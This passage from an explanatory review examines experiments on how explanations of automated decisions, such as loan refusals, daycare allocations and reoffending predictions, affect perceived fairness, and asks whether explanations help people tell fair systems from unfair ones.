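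Organisations can also ask a language model to write the explanation. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model could make balanced decisions and still explain them unequally. In its example, a hiring system rejects two candidates with identical qualifications, one with a stereotypically white male name and one with a Black female name. One receives feedback that invites a second look once they have addressed a gap, and the other receives a curt statement that the candidate does not appear to meet the requirements. If the results for loans carry over, the candidate who received the curt statement would feel much less well informed, even though the decisions were the same. An average rating across all applicants would not show this difference.

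### Does AI literacy change the effect?

People who say they know more about AI tend to feel better informed. Schoeffer and colleagues measured AI literacy with four questions about people's own knowledge, confidence and work experience. In their path model, each additional point of literacy was associated with informational fairness ratings 0.59 points higher. A full point is a large difference in literacy, since the standard deviation of the scores was 0.61. Literacy was also associated with higher trust, almost entirely through informational fairness (0.59 × 0.78 ≈ 0.46). The direct effect was −0.02, too small to distinguish from zero.

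People who know how such systems work may learn more from the same notice. Or confident people may rate both their own knowledge and their understanding of a decision more highly. The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities because the team could not assign literacy at random.

Yurrita and colleagues looked at whether explanations help some people more than others. Participants with low AI literacy gave poor ratings when Kim received no explanation and much higher ones when Kim did. Ratings rose less among participants with high AI literacy, perhaps because they could already guess from the list of factors roughly how the bank's system worked.

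If that is right, explanations have the largest effect on people who know least about AI. But the evidence is weak. The team had not planned this analysis, the difference accounted for only about 2% of the variation, and the result would have failed the strict threshold set for the main hypotheses. In the written answers, 23 of the 134 people who saw an explanation were concerned that more information can be harder to understand, and some thought that only people familiar with AI would follow it. Neither team tested whether participants understood the explanations correctly, so a reader who knows little about AI might misread a notice and still feel well informed.

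### How good are the questionnaires?

All these results depend on questions that researchers have often adapted without much testing. In *How Reliable Are AI User Studies?*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues examined 43 studies of perceived fairness. Nineteen of them measured it with a single question, and only one had checked, even partly, that its questions measured what they were meant to.

The same researchers then adapted the standard workplace fairness scale to AI chatbots and tested it on 122 people in the United States. The answers were consistent with one another but no longer divided into separate facets, so people seemed to be expressing one general opinion. If that also happened in the loan experiments, comparing 0.27 for informational fairness with 0.87 for procedural fairness would make little sense, because both would measure much the same thing.

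The loan experiments give some reason to think that a single general opinion did not drive all the fairness ratings. Explanations raised informational fairness without significantly raising the procedural average, while the right to contest did raise that average. A single general opinion should have moved both ratings together. The ratings differed partly because one scale covers explanations and the other covers correction, but participants evidently responded to the content of each question. The facets may be harder to tell apart in a chatbot conversation, which involves no obvious procedure or refusal, than in a story about a loan.

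The measures of AI literacy also have problems. Tolsdorf and colleagues discarded the most widely cited validated scale after finding that 47 of the 66 possible pairs of its twelve questions were only weakly related. The four questions in the first loan experiment fell short of one common standard for how well a set of questions measures a single trait, although they met two others.

Bock and Rosenthal-von der Pütten (2025) developed and validated a newer scale of general attitudes toward algorithmic decisions, covering beliefs about how objective, ethical and effective the systems are. Researchers could give it to participants before showing them a notice, to separate their existing beliefs from their reaction to the explanation. Another newer scale, from Mishra and Khazanchi's (2025) *Perceived Fairness and the Machine Learning Development Process*, concerns how developers build a system,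 so it would not show whether a refused applicant felt adequately informed.

Rasel and colleagues designed their 2025 questionnaire to reach people earlier studies missed. Yurrita and colleagues recruited only native English speakers from wealthier countries, and much of the other research is also Western. The new questionnaire, written in Bangla and English for people in Bangladesh, covers ride-sharing, beauty filters, targeted advertising, educational recommendations and AI assistants. Its questions are about how people notice possible unfairness, what harm or benefit they see in it, and what transparency and control they expect. Rasel and colleagues planned to survey 450 to 500 people, at least a quarter of them from rural areas, with paper forms and spoken help for those who need them.

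The questionnaire does not have separate scales for informational and procedural fairness, so its results could not be compared directly with those of the loan experiments. When the questionnaire was published in August 2025, the team had tested it on only eight to ten people and was still collecting data. A pilot that small cannot show whether the questions measure perceived fairness reliably, though it can reveal confusing wording.

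## Which kinds of explanation seem fairest?

Reasons that apply a rule to the person's own case seem fairer than a general rule alone, and much fairer than no reason. The style of the explanation matters less. People who see only one style give similar ratings whichever style it is, and they show clear preferences mainly when they can compare several. In those comparisons, they rate descriptions of a similar past case lowest.

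### Four styles, alone and side by side

Binns and colleagues tested feature attributions, counterfactuals, similar past cases and statistics on similar people. Every scenario they used ended badly for the person concerned, for example with a lender refusing a loan, an employer denying a promotion or a bank freezing an account.

The team began by interviewing 19 people in a small British city, who thought aloud as they rated 15 cases. It then recruited 325 people online and randomly divided them into five groups of 65. Four groups each read a dozen cases explained in a single style, and the fifth received no explanation. Another 65 people read about applicants whom four lenders or four insurers had turned down. Each company used a different style, so these participants could compare all four.

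Among people who saw a single style, most ratings did not differ significantly between styles. The exceptions were ratings of whether the process was fair, in the loan cases only (*p* = 0.046), and whether the factors were appropriate (*p* = 0.001). Because the team tested several questions across several kinds of decision, the first result could easily be chance, but the second is harder to dismiss.

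Among people who compared four explanation styles, ratings of the process and the factors differed significantly by style for both loans and insurance, but ratings of whether the applicant deserved the outcome differed significantly only for loans. People consistently rated explanations that cited similar past cases below counterfactuals, and occasionally below the other styles too.

The larger experiment suggests that the styles of explanation differ little from one another, but it doesn't show whether any of them is better than no explanation, because the published tests appear to leave out the group that received none. Binns and colleagues report the tests with 3 and 258 degrees of freedom. The first number is one less than the number of groups compared, which implies four groups, and the second fits about 260 people. Comparing all five groups would have given 4 and 320. With 65 people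 in each group, the tests could also have missed differences smaller than about half a standard deviation.

The team also correlated people's answers to the different questions:

| Judgements compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Fair process and deserved outcome | 0.69 |
| Fair process and appropriate factors | 0.60 |
| Appropriate factors and deserved outcome | 0.51 |
| Understanding and fair process | 0.40 |
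| Understanding and appropriate factors | 0.40 |
| Understanding and deserved outcome | 0.36 |

People who said they understood the process tended to call it fair, but this correlation is much weaker than the one between calling the process fair and calling the outcome deserved. The researchers had not expected people who understood the process to be more likely to approve of the factors it used, since someone who understands a process may see that it relies on the wrong factors. As with the workplace correlations, cause and effect could run either way.

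These figures allow the same rough check as the workplace correlations. If understanding affected judgements of the outcome only through judgements of the procedure, understanding and outcome judgements should correlate at about 0.40 × 0.69, or 0.28. The actual correlation is 0.36. The gap is smaller than in the workplace studies and could be due to chance.

### Reasons about the individual case

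The German experiment by Henning and Langenbach compared giving each kind of reason with giving no reason. Each participant read refusals in all three cases (asylum, daycare and university), with the same kind of reason throughout. Some participants received letters signed by an official named Meyer, while others received letters stating that the decision was fully automated.

Participants rated how fair the decision was and how appropriately the authority had treated the applicant, each from 1 to 7. The two ratings correlated at 0.88, so people barely distinguished between them, and the researchers averaged them. The table describes the letters to a mother who wanted a place for her daughter at a bilingual daycare centre near home, but the ratings are averages over all three decisions.

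| Kind of reason | What the mother learned | Human decision | Automated decision | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The authority could not offer her a place | 3.22 | 2.66 | 0.56 |
| Empty | The allocation followed the applicable regulations | 3.63 | 2.94 | 0.69 |
| Abstract rule | The allocation depended on capacity at the centres that parents select | 3.60 | 3.13 | 0.47 |
| Counterfactual | The abstract rule, and that she could have received an offer if she had considered centres farther away | 3.98 | 3.76 | 0.21 |
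| Causal | The abstract rule, and that the centres she chose had no free places | 4.04 | 3.87 | 0.17 |

Because of rounding, some gaps differ slightly from the differences between the ratings shown. The paper's appendix lists the automated ratings for causal and counterfactual reasons the other way round, but only the order above matches the results in its main text.

The letters with individual reasons also contained the abstract rule, so comparing them with the letter that gave only the abstract rule shows the effect of adding an individual reason. Adding one raised ratings of automated decisions by 0.6 to 0.7 points and of human decisions by about 0.4. An automated decision with an individual reason scored higher than a human decision with only the abstract rule. But no kind of reason led people to see the refusals as clearly fair. The best letters moved opinion from fairly negative to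 roughly neutral, near the scale's midpoint of 4.

In the German experiment, people rated an automated decision 1.2 points higher when they were given a causal reason than when they learned only the result. The loan experiments produced a much lower estimate of 0.3 points, but it covered only the effect of feeling informed, and the comparison group saw a list of factors.

Even the empty reason helped, by about 0.4 points for human decisions and 0.3 for automated ones. This seems to conflict with the study by Skarlicki, Folger and Gee, in which a polite message with no real content made people perceive more unfairness. One difference is that the German letters referred to regulations, which may have reassured readers that the authority had not acted arbitrarily. But the empty reason did little to make automation acceptable, since the gap between human and automated decisions was widest when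 this reason was given.

Individual reasons narrowed that gap most for the university application, to less than 0.1 points. For the asylum seeker, the remaining gap of about 0.2 points was not statistically significant. In the daycare case, the gap was still significant, at 0.26 points with the causal reason and 0.36 with the counterfactual.

People rated causal and counterfactual reasons about equally fair overall, but in the daycare case they rated the causal reason significantly fairer. The counterfactual may have sounded like a criticism of the mother for wanting a centre within walking distance, whereas the causal reason attributed the problem to a lack of places.

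In the university case, the abstract rule raised ratings by 0.17 points compared with no reason, while the empty reason raised them by 0.51. Henning and Langenbach suggest that the length of the university's rule may have overloaded readers. The rule may also have done worse because it seemed to contradict the decision. The letter gave a grade limit of 2.10, and the applicant had a 1.90, which is a better grade in the German system. Readers could see that she had met the only numerical requirement in the letter, but not why the university had still refused her. The counterfactual showed that she had 8 credit points in physiological and biological psychology and needed 10.

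All three decisions followed fairly simple rules. Henning and Langenbach caution that the results may not apply to discretionary decisions or to systems that rely on statistical patterns. These figures come from their 2024 discussion paper, and Erasmus University Rotterdam lists a 2026 version in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*.

### Explaining the model or explaining the case

Machine learning researchers call an explanation global if it describes how a model works for everyone, and local if it concerns one person's result. The lender's general rule is global, and a counterfactual is local. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) tested whether this difference affects how well people notice unfair treatment.

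The researchers trained a model on records of criminal defendants in Florida to predict who would reoffend. The records come from research on COMPAS, a commercial system that American judges use for the same purpose. Reporters at ProPublica found that COMPAS often overestimated the risk posed by Black defendants. The researchers made two versions of their model, one trained on the raw data and the other on data they had adjusted to reduce racial bias.

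Then 160 people in the United States each judged predictions about six defendants. For some of these defendants, changing their race in the data would have changed the raw-data model's prediction. Each participant saw one of four styles, which the team had adapted from Binns and colleagues:

| Style | Scope | What participants saw |
|---|---|---|
| Feature influence | Global | How strongly each characteristic counts for or against any defendant |
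| Statistics on similar people | Global | The share of past defendants with each characteristic who had the predicted outcome |
| Counterfactual | Local | Which changes to this defendant's details would have reversed the prediction |
| Similar past cases | Local | How many past defendants had identical details, and what share of them had the predicted outcome |

Participants rated predictions as less fair when race had changed the outcome, and this gap was larger with local explanations. The difference between counterfactuals and feature influence was significant (*p* = 0.02), while the other comparisons between local and global styles were weaker. A counterfactual could show directly that the model would have made the opposite prediction about a defendant of another race. With a global explanation, participants had to work out for themselves whether race had changed the prediction in this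 case.

People's reactions depended on their own views. About a third of participants thought it fair, or at least not unfair, to use race in such predictions. They did not rate the raw-data model as less fair than the adjusted one, and they were not bothered, as others were, by counterfactuals that mentioned race. People who already trusted machine learning gave higher ratings when they saw global explanations, especially feature influence.

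Explanations based on similar past cases again seemed least fair, although the evidence is weak. Participants rated them slightly below explanations based on feature influence (*p* = 0.06) and on statistics about similar people (*p* = 0.08). Only about 40 people saw each style, and there was no comparison group without an explanation.

Participants' comments suggest why this style did badly. One objected that the software had compared a defendant with only 22 people with identical details, of whom barely more than half had reoffended. For 16% of the defendants in the test data, most people with identical details had the opposite outcome to the one predicted. For another 24%, the outcomes were split almost evenly. For both groups, an accurate account of similar cases gives people good reason to doubt the prediction.

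In this experiment, a low fairness rating was often the right response, because the counterfactuals that made predictions seem least fair accurately showed that the predictions depended on race.

### Why the studies disagree

Among people who saw a single style of explanation, Binns and colleagues found few differences, whereas Henning and Langenbach found large ones, partly because they varied different things. In Binns and colleagues' British experiment, everyone read the applicant's details and learned that the computer had used them, so even people given the vaguest explanation also had a list of inputs. Henning and Langenbach's German letters ranged from no information about the decision to a rule and its application. When Henning and Langenbach compared two forms with similar content, causal and counterfactual, they also found no overall difference, despite having more than 400 people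 in each group. This fits with the experiment that varied the amount of information in loan notices, where content had a clear effect.

*From Explaining to Engaging* describes a survey of 562 people about an AI system in child welfare. The content of the explanation stayed fairly constant, but some people read a fixed version, others could reorder the factors in the decision, and a third group could ask questions. Interactivity had no significant effect on perceived fairness. The content of the explanation and people's existing attitudes to AI mattered more.

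Perceived fairness also depends on whether people can compare explanation styles. Binns and colleagues suggest that people who repeatedly see one style may get used to it and start judging the applicant's circumstances instead. A driver who is told only about Claire, the earlier customer who had an accident, may accept that as a normal explanation, but it would seem inadequate next to a notice that gives the change needed for a cheaper rate. Side-by-side tests may therefore exaggerate how much style matters to an applicant who receives a single letter. They are more realistic for someone who applies to several lenders for a mortgage.

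Explanations of the same style can also reveal quite different things. Counterfactuals did well when they concerned matters such as income, and badly when they concerned race. Dodge and colleagues criticise the earlier British experiments by Binns and colleagues, who wrote their explanations by hand and did not base them on the same cases. A difference between two styles might therefore have come from the facts in the explanations. Dodge and colleagues used a program to generate all four styles for the same defendants, which makes their comparison cleaner.

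None of these experiments shows how people react to an explanation of a decision about themselves. Personal circumstances may matter. In the German data, participants with children rated the daycare refusal 0.15 points lower than other participants did, but people who had experience of daycare allocation, directly or through someone close to them, rated it about 0.2 points higher. A real applicant has more cause to study the letter and to resent it, so it is hard to predict whether giving individual reasons would have a larger or smaller effect.

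### What people want to know

Many participants want a system to judge everyone by the same standard. In the experiment on reoffending, some called the software fair because it was impartial or relied on objective data. Others thought it unfair to group people together at all. The title of the paper by Binns and colleagues comes from an interviewee who objected that a system was "reducing a human being to a percentage" and ignoring the actual ability of the man it assessed. The demand for a common standard conflicts with the demand for individual treatment, but a letter that gives a general rule and then applies it to the case partly meets both. This may partly explain why individual reasons did so well in Germany.

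People also want to see how each fact affected the result. One interviewee understood every factor in an explanation but not how the factors combined to produce the decision. Participants in the reoffending experiment complained that percentages for groups of defendants did not clearly lead to a prediction. Dodge and colleagues noticed that people generally preferred explanations that link each input to the decision, such as feature influence and counterfactuals, to those that describe other people.

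People who see the numbers may raise further objections. An interviewee who learned that existing debts had lowered an applicant's score by seven points agreed that debt was relevant but thought the penalty was disproportionate. Another wanted to know why the cut-off was set at that level. Feature attributions and counterfactuals don't answer these questions, which are about the organisation's choices. Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that decision subjects need to know a system's purpose and rationale as well as how it weighs its inputs. In the loan example, the lender would have to explain why a year in the same job is worth ten points.

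The interviewees also valued explanations that a person could act on. One approved of a lender that told a rejected applicant he would have succeeded with £2,000 more income or a smaller loan. Another dismissed the information that banks had frozen the accounts of 1.5% of women, because nobody could act on it. Interviewees were also more likely to call an outcome undeserved when it depended on something outside the person's control, such as gender or place of birth.

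Yet an explanation can seem fair even when the person can't act on it. In the German experiment, the asylum seeker learned that the authority would have let him move if his wife or child had lived in Hamburg instead of his sister. He could hardly change that, but people rated this counterfactual at least as highly as the causal reason. They may have rated it highly because it showed which relatives the rule covered.

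People may also prefer one kind of explanation even when it is no more useful to them than another. In 2025, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, asked 100 people to act as career counsellors for students whom employers had rejected for internships. The counsellors chose courses to help each student reapply successfully as soon as possible. They saw either a counterfactual, which named a set of skill levels that would have been enough, or a ranked list of the three most important skills. 74% preferred the counterfactual, but their plans succeeded about as often with the list (77.2%) as with the counterfactual (78.5%).

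Whether the counterfactual or the list led to faster plans depended on the timetable. When the courses that the counterfactual pointed to were available early, successful plans took an average of 2.00 semesters with the counterfactual and 2.08 with the list. When one of those courses came late, they took 2.90 semesters with the counterfactual and 2.47 with the list. Most counsellors followed the counterfactual closely even when a quicker route existed. The employer's system had no data on the timetable, just as a lender's system may have no data showing that an applicant cares for a child and cannot work more hours. In a further experiment, Upadhyay and colleagues gave counsellors two counterfactuals instead of one. More plans succeeded than with the list, but the plans still took longer when the timetable was awkward.

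The experiment measured preference and success, not perceived fairness, and even the preference for counterfactuals may not be general. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn and Alikhani, 2025) compared six styles of explanation in settings such as loans, medical diagnosis and film recommendations. The styles included a complete list of causes, comparisons with similar people, and contrasts with someone who had the opposite result or with the person's own past. Contrasts, including counterfactuals, were not generally the most popular or the easiest to understand. People's preferences varied with the setting, their own characteristics and the mental effort the explanation required.

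## When do explanations fail to raise perceived fairness, or lower it?

Explanations do not reliably make decisions seem fairer. The review by Starke and colleagues, which searched the literature up to March 2021, found mixed results. In one study, explanations made automated news recommendations seem fairer. In another, they raised or lowered fairness ratings depending on what people learned. Of two experiments on transparency more generally, one found an effect and the other did not. The review does not average these results, and an average would not show why some explanations fail, which is the more useful question.

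### The outcome can matter more

People tend to judge a process as fairer when it gives them what they want. Psychologists call this the effect of outcome favourability. A favourable outcome can still be unfair, as when someone wins a case they deserved to lose.

Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, measured this effect with 579 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers read that the platform was trying out an algorithm to award its Masters qualification, which gives access to better-paid work. Each worker submitted an ID and was told that they had passed or failed. The researchers assigned the results at random and disclosed this only at the end, so participants, unlike those in most experiments on explanations, had reason to believe that the decision was about them.

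Participants also saw the algorithm's error rates for different groups, which were either nearly equal or far apart, such as 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women. Finally, they read that the organisation published either many details of the algorithm on the web or none.

Failing lowered perceived fairness by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale, and unequal error rates lowered it by 0.41. Publishing details lowered it by 0.15, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from a drop of about 0.38 to a gain of about 0.07, so any benefit was probably tiny.

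This is weak evidence against explanations, though, because participants read only a sentence saying that details were available, with no reason for their own result. In the German experiment on public authorities, reasons about the individual case raised ratings of automated refusals by up to 1.2 points, also on a seven-point scale. The two experiments differ too much to compare exactly, but a good reason may offset much of the effect of a bad result.

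Publishing details seemed to make people judge a biased algorithm more harshly. Unequal error rates lowered fairness ratings by about half a point more when the organisation was open about its methods. Wang and colleagues suggest that openness leads people to expect a fairer process. People might also reason that an organisation that publishes its accuracy figures must know about the problem. But the result only just reached significance, and it was one of ten such combinations of factors the researchers tested, so it could be due to chance.

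People tend to rate a decision as fairer when it favours them, which makes fairness ratings hard to use as a measure of quality. A lender could raise its average rating by approving more loans, without improving its formula or its notices. To find out whether a new notice helps, it would have to compare ratings from applicants who received the same result.

### Disliking what the explanation reveals

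An explanation can also lower ratings by showing people something they object to. Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* with 71 people in 23 groups. The groups used an algorithm to divide snacks and drinks to take home. Each person gave points to the items they wanted, and the algorithm decided who received what.

Participants rated the division before and after an explanation, which included a step-by-step account of the algorithm's rules and a table of everyone's points and the items they received. The researchers separated participants who first rated the outcome 6 or 7 out of 7 from those who first rated it lower.

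| Outcome rated | Participants | Before explanation | After explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own share | 44 who first rated it fair | 6.50 | 5.89 |
| Own share | 27 others | 3.56 | 4.04 |
| Own share | All 71 | 5.38 | 5.19 |
| Whole group's division | 28 who first rated it fair | 6.36 | 6.14 |
| Whole group's division | 43 others | 3.77 | 4.32 |
| Whole group's division | All 71 | 4.79 | 5.04 |

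Satisfied people were less satisfied after the explanation and dissatisfied people were more satisfied, but some of this would probably have happened without any explanation. People who give an unusually high rating once tend to give a lower one the next time, and people who give an unusually low rating tend to give a higher one. The rows for all 71 people, which average the two groups, weighted by size, avoid this problem. They show a small fall for people's own shares and a small rise for the whole division. Without a comparison group that received no explanation, it is hard to say whether either change is real.

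The interviews are more informative about why people changed their minds. Some participants had felt sorry for a person who received items the participants disliked, and were relieved to see that the person had wanted them. Others had received their first choice and assumed everyone else had too, so they lowered their ratings when the table showed that some people had done much worse.

One man read the algorithm's fairness rule without objecting, and disagreed with it only when he saw the result for his group. The algorithm multiplied together the number of points each person's share was worth to them, and chose the division with the highest product. If it could give two people either shares worth 600 and 500 points or shares worth 540 points each, it would choose the unequal division, because 600 × 500 is 300,000 and 540 × 540 is only 291,600. The man would have preferred a smaller gap between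 the best and worst shares.

Starke and colleagues describe a similar result from a study in which people who understood a mathematical definition of fairness were more likely to reject it. Their rejection did not come from misunderstanding. Likewise, one participant in the snack experiment learned from the table that another person's share was worth about a third as much as his own, which he could not otherwise have known. He called the division unfair, and he may have been right.

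People can also change their minds about something they dislike if they hear a good reason for it. In another study in the review, people generally opposed using race and gender in a system that assessed defendants before trial. Support rose substantially once they learned that including these factors could lead to better outcomes for minority groups. An explanation that only listed the factors would not have changed their minds.

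### Too much detail, or the wrong kind

Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* describes a university class in which some teaching assistants marked more harshly than others. Students were reassured when the instructor promised to correct the grades statistically, but became upset again when the instructor showed them the original and corrected grades.

Kizilcec's 2016 experiment tested the same sequence on 103 people taking an online course. Other students graded their essays, and an algorithm adjusted the grades for harsh or unreliable markers. A certificate depended on the grade. Each participant received one of three notices, assigned at random, and then answered four questions about how fair and accurate the grading was, how well they understood it and how much they trusted their peers. The table gives the average answers on a scale from 0 to 6.

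| Notice | Grade lower than expected | Grade about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and a description of the adjustment | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, description and the original peer grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Across all participants, the notices made no significant difference to trust. Among disappointed students, however, the description was associated with higher trust and the original grades with lower trust. Kizilcec concludes that designers should provide a moderate amount of information.

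The experiment gives only limited support for that advice. The six groups averaged about 17 people. The description closed the gap between disappointed and other students partly because the others gave lower ratings (3.70, against 4.18 with the grade alone). Only one of the four questions was about fairness, so the effect on perceived fairness alone could be different.

The original grades may have done harm for reasons other than their quantity. Students who saw them reported understanding the system less well than those who saw only the description, so the grades may have been confusing. They may also have drawn attention back to the disappointing result. Students could also learn from them that the adjustment had lowered their score, or that two peers had disagreed widely about the same essay, and either would be a sensible reason to trust the final grade less.

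More detail does not always have this effect. In the experiment with four loan notices, people felt better informed when the notices were longer. The added details helped explain the refusal, whereas the original essay grades may have raised questions that the notice did not answer.

Research on automated job interviews also suggests that the kind of detail matters. Langer, Baum and colleagues (2021), in *Spare me the details*, asked 124 German students to imagine applying for a job and showed them a video of an interview conducted by software. Before the video, some learned what the software would analyse, such as what applicants say and how they say it. Some learned why the employer used it, for example because it predicts job performance. Others learned both or neither.

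Applicants reacted better to the justification than to the description, which sometimes made their reactions worse. Neither made the employer more attractive than giving no information did. An earlier study had already found that telling applicants which features the software analyses, such as their nonverbal behaviour, could make the process seem less fair. Applicants may dislike the idea of a computer judging their tone of voice.

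These notices came before the interview, so they could not explain a rejection. Still, the more popular notice may be less useful, which is a problem for anyone who chooses explanations by their ratings. Applicants can object to the analysis of their voice only if they know about it, whereas they cannot easily check a claim that the software predicts job performance.

### Does it matter whether a person or a machine explains?

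Two experiments from 2021 seem to disagree about when explanations fail to raise perceived fairness. In *What to expect from opening up 'black boxes'?*, Schlicker, Langer and colleagues (2021) asked 209 healthcare workers to imagine that either a person or an automated system had refused their holiday request. Some received no explanation, and others received one based on treating everyone equally or on what each person deserved. Giving no explanation lowered perceived informational fairness only when a person had made the decision.

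In *Perceptions of Fairness and Trustworthiness Based on Explanations*, Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl (2021) analysed answers from 196 people who read about loan refusals, explained as in the longest of the four loan notices. Half read that a company representative had made the decision and half that an automated system had. The researchers expected the person to score higher, but informational fairness averaged 3.68 out of 5 for the system and 3.47 for the person (*p* = 0.017). Trustworthiness ratings did not differ significantly.

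The system's advantage was significant among people with high AI literacy but not among those with low literacy. Many participants wrote that a computer is objective because it only looks at numbers, though one pointed out that somebody had decided how to program it.

The two experiments made different comparisons, so both results could be correct. Schlicker and colleagues compared explained decisions with unexplained ones. Schoeffer and colleagues explained every decision and compared people with machines, so their experiment cannot show whether explaining helped. People may judge an explanation against what they expected to receive. If they expect reasons from a manager but not from a computer, a missing explanation will disappoint them only when a manager made the decision. A thorough explanation from a manager will then only meet their expectations, while the same explanation from a computer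 will exceed them.

That account implies that explaining a computer's decisions should make them seem fairer, but in the holiday experiment explanations apparently had no such effect. The groups were small, with about 35 people each if they were equal in size, but a benefit as large as the one in the loan experiments, around one standard deviation, would probably still have shown up.

The content of the explanations may account for the rest. The holiday explanations cited a general principle, while the loan notices showed what had counted against a particular applicant. This fits the German experiment, where a general rule did much less to raise the perceived fairness of automated decisions than reasons about the individual case. The type of decision could also matter. A holiday request can depend on family circumstances that a computer might ignore, while a loan looks more like a calculation.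 An experiment could separate these possibilities by having human and automated decision-makers give the same general and individual reasons for both kinds of decision.

Results from other comparisons of people and machines are just as mixed. A review by Starke and colleagues found fourteen such comparisons. Some favoured humans, some favoured algorithms and some found no difference. In one study in the review, people rated the two as equally fair at mechanical tasks but preferred humans for tasks that seem to need human judgement.

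Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, found in two experiments that people considered proceedings before an AI judge less fair than those before a human judge. The gap shrank when the AI's decisions were easier to interpret, and also when the parties had a hearing. It therefore seems unlikely that people disregard explanations just because they come from a machine, even in court.

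### When to expect a positive effect

An explanation is most likely to make a decision seem fairer when the result is bad or surprising and the person does not know the reason. In the grading experiment, only disappointed students seemed to benefit, which fits the older research on managers.

The explanation also has to give the reason this person got this result. Describing the software or stating that details are available online does not do that. Extra information should help as long as it answers a question the reader already has.

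It probably helps if people can act on what they learn. In the last stage of the snack experiment, participants could change the division and discuss it with their group. The average rating rose from 5.19 to 6.00 for people's own shares and from 5.04 to 5.92 for the whole division, although only 22% of the groups changed anything. Many participants said they had looked for a better division and found none. The discussion may also have raised the ratings, so the ability to change the division may not explain the whole rise.

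Finally, the person must find the reasons acceptable, which better writing cannot guarantee. Suppose the lender in the loan example publishes its formula, and its fairness ratings fall because applicants object to the points for job tenure. If job tenure has no bearing on whether women repay, as in the earlier example, the applicants have found a real fault. The lender could correct the formula, or it could stop publishing it and wait for the ratings to recover. Lee and colleagues warn that companies may stop publishing once they learn that transparency can lower perceived fairness, and may reduce transparency specifically for the people who receive the worst outcomes.

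## Can an explanation make an unfair decision seem fair?

An explanation can make an unfair decision seem fair. Most experiments so far could not have detected this, because they measured whether fairness ratings rose, not whether the system deserved higher ones. A better test is to show people a fair system and an unfair one, and check whether the explanation helps them tell the two apart.

### A test that average ratings miss

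Let D be the mean fairness rating of a fair system minus the mean rating of an unfair one. In this invented example, people rate two lending systems from 1 to 5:

| Notice | Fair system | Unfair system | Average | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Explanation A | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Explanation B | 4.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

Explanation A makes both systems seem fairer, but people still can't tell which system is actually fairer. Explanation B lets them see the difference. A researcher who looked only at the average fairness ratings would recommend A and conclude that B had no effect.

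Explanation A gets a higher average rating than explanation B unless every lender uses the fair system, in which case the averages are equal. If a proportion *p* of lenders use the fair system, the average rating is 4 with A and 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*, with B. A lender with the unfair system gains the most from A, which earns it two points more than B.

People may be able to tell the systems apart without any explanation, so researchers need a comparison group that gets no explanation to see how much an explanation changes D. D also doesn't measure how high the ratings are. Scores of 2.0 and 1.0 give a D of 1.0, even though people reject the fair system too. Calculating D also requires someone to decide which system counts as fair.

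The idea behind D comes from *Appropriate Fairness Perceptions?* (Schoeffer and Kuehl, 2021), which argues that an explanation should raise perceived fairness if and only if the system is fair. Schoeffer and Kuehl designed an experiment using the same 480 home-loan applications as the experiment with four loan notices. One version of the system would approve men and women at the same rate, and the other would decide entirely or mainly by gender. Each participant would read about refusals by one version, explained in one of the four styles that Binns and colleagues tested, and another group would get no explanation. The questionnaire would also check that participants object to unequal approval rates, since people who don't object have no reason to rate the second version as less fair.

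One of the four styles, which describes a similar past case, seems bound to fail this test. The program would find that case by comparing applicants' details, without using the model, so a given applicant would see the same case under either version. Schoeffer and Kuehl published the design without results.

### Experiments with fair and unfair systems

The study of reoffending predictions by Dodge and colleagues came close to this design, because it compared a model trained on raw data with one trained on adjusted data. In the raw-data model, being African American had a weight of 0.177 towards predicting reoffending. The adjustment changed this weight to −0.036, while accuracy stayed at about 67%. Participants rated the adjusted model as fairer (*p* = 0.03 after allowing for their existing views), so D was positive overall, though not among those who accepted the use of race. But every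 participant saw an explanation, so we can't tell from this experiment whether explanations widened the gap.

*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 experiment by Angerschmid and colleagues with a less encouraging result: explanations raised trust and perceived fairness even when the scenario presented the model as unfair. In the invented example, Explanation A likewise makes the unfair system seem fairer and more trustworthy.

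In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) kept the decisions constant and changed only the explanation. They asked 600 people on Prolific to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher. An AI recommended an answer for each biography, and participants earned five pence for each one they classified correctly.

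A third of the participants saw only the AI's recommendations. The rest also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI. For half of this group, those words were relevant to the task, such as "faculty" or "kindergarten". For the other half, they were associated with gender, some obviously, such as "husband" and "wife", and others less so, such as "dance" and "engineering". Each set of highlights came from a real model trained on only that kind of word. The team chose biographies on which the two models agreed, so everyone received the same 14 recommendations.

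Those recommendations followed gender stereotypes. The AI labelled three of the four female professors as teachers but none of the three male professors. It labelled three of the four male teachers as professors but none of the three female teachers. The team picked these cases to represent the errors such models tend to make, so errors are more common among them than in the models' usual output.

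Participants who saw task-relevant words rated the AI's fairness 3.53 out of 5 on average, while those who saw gendered words rated it 2.54. The gap is about one standard deviation, although the recommendations were identical.

Whether that gap is a mistake depends on the standard of fairness. Participants were right to prefer the first model if a fair system is one that ignores gender. But if a fair system's errors must fall equally on men and women, the two models were equally unfair on these cases, even though participants rated one of them above the midpoint of the scale. Participants never learned the correct answers, so they could not see the pattern of errors. The group without highlighting did not rate fairness, so there is no baseline to show whether highlighting task-relevant words raised the rating or highlighting gendered words lowered it.

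### Do people act on these impressions?

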